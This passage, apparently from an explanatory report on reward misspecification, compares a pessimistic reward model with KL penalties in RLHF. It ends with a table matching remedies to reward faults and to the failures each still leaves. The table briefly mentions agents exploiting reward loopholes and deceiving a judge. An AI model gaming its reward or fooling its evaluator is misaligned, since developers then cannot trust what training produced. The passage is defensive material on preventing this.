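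A developer can also make the reward itself pessimistic, so that it does not overrate unfamiliar behavior. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared such a reward for language models with an ordinary one. A KL penalty greatly improved the model trained on the ordinary reward, but training on the pessimistic reward worked better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty mainly compensates for overestimates, and that a developer who has removed the overestimates can let the agent move further from its starting point.

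### Matching the remedy to the fault

These remedies apply only when the reward is at fault. A deceived judge first needs a better view of the scene. A developer can combine several of these remedies, along with some from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the instruction using demonstrations | Reward for unfinished attempts | Failures that no recording shows |
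| Add corrupted demonstrations | Reward for botched attempts | Failures unlike the corrupted ones |
| Record in several environments | Ambiguity and spurious features | Situations unlike any of those recorded |
| Update or repair the reward from comparisons | Loopholes the agent has found, and errors from a wrong behavioural model | Errors the judge cannot see, and loopholes found in longer training |
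| Average several reward models | Errors that differ between models | Errors the models share |
| Penalise departure from a trusted policy | Errors on unfamiliar behaviour | Errors on familiar behaviour, and lost improvements |
| Plan cautiously over many rewards | Ambiguity that the data cannot resolve | A true reward unlike any candidate, and missed opportunities |
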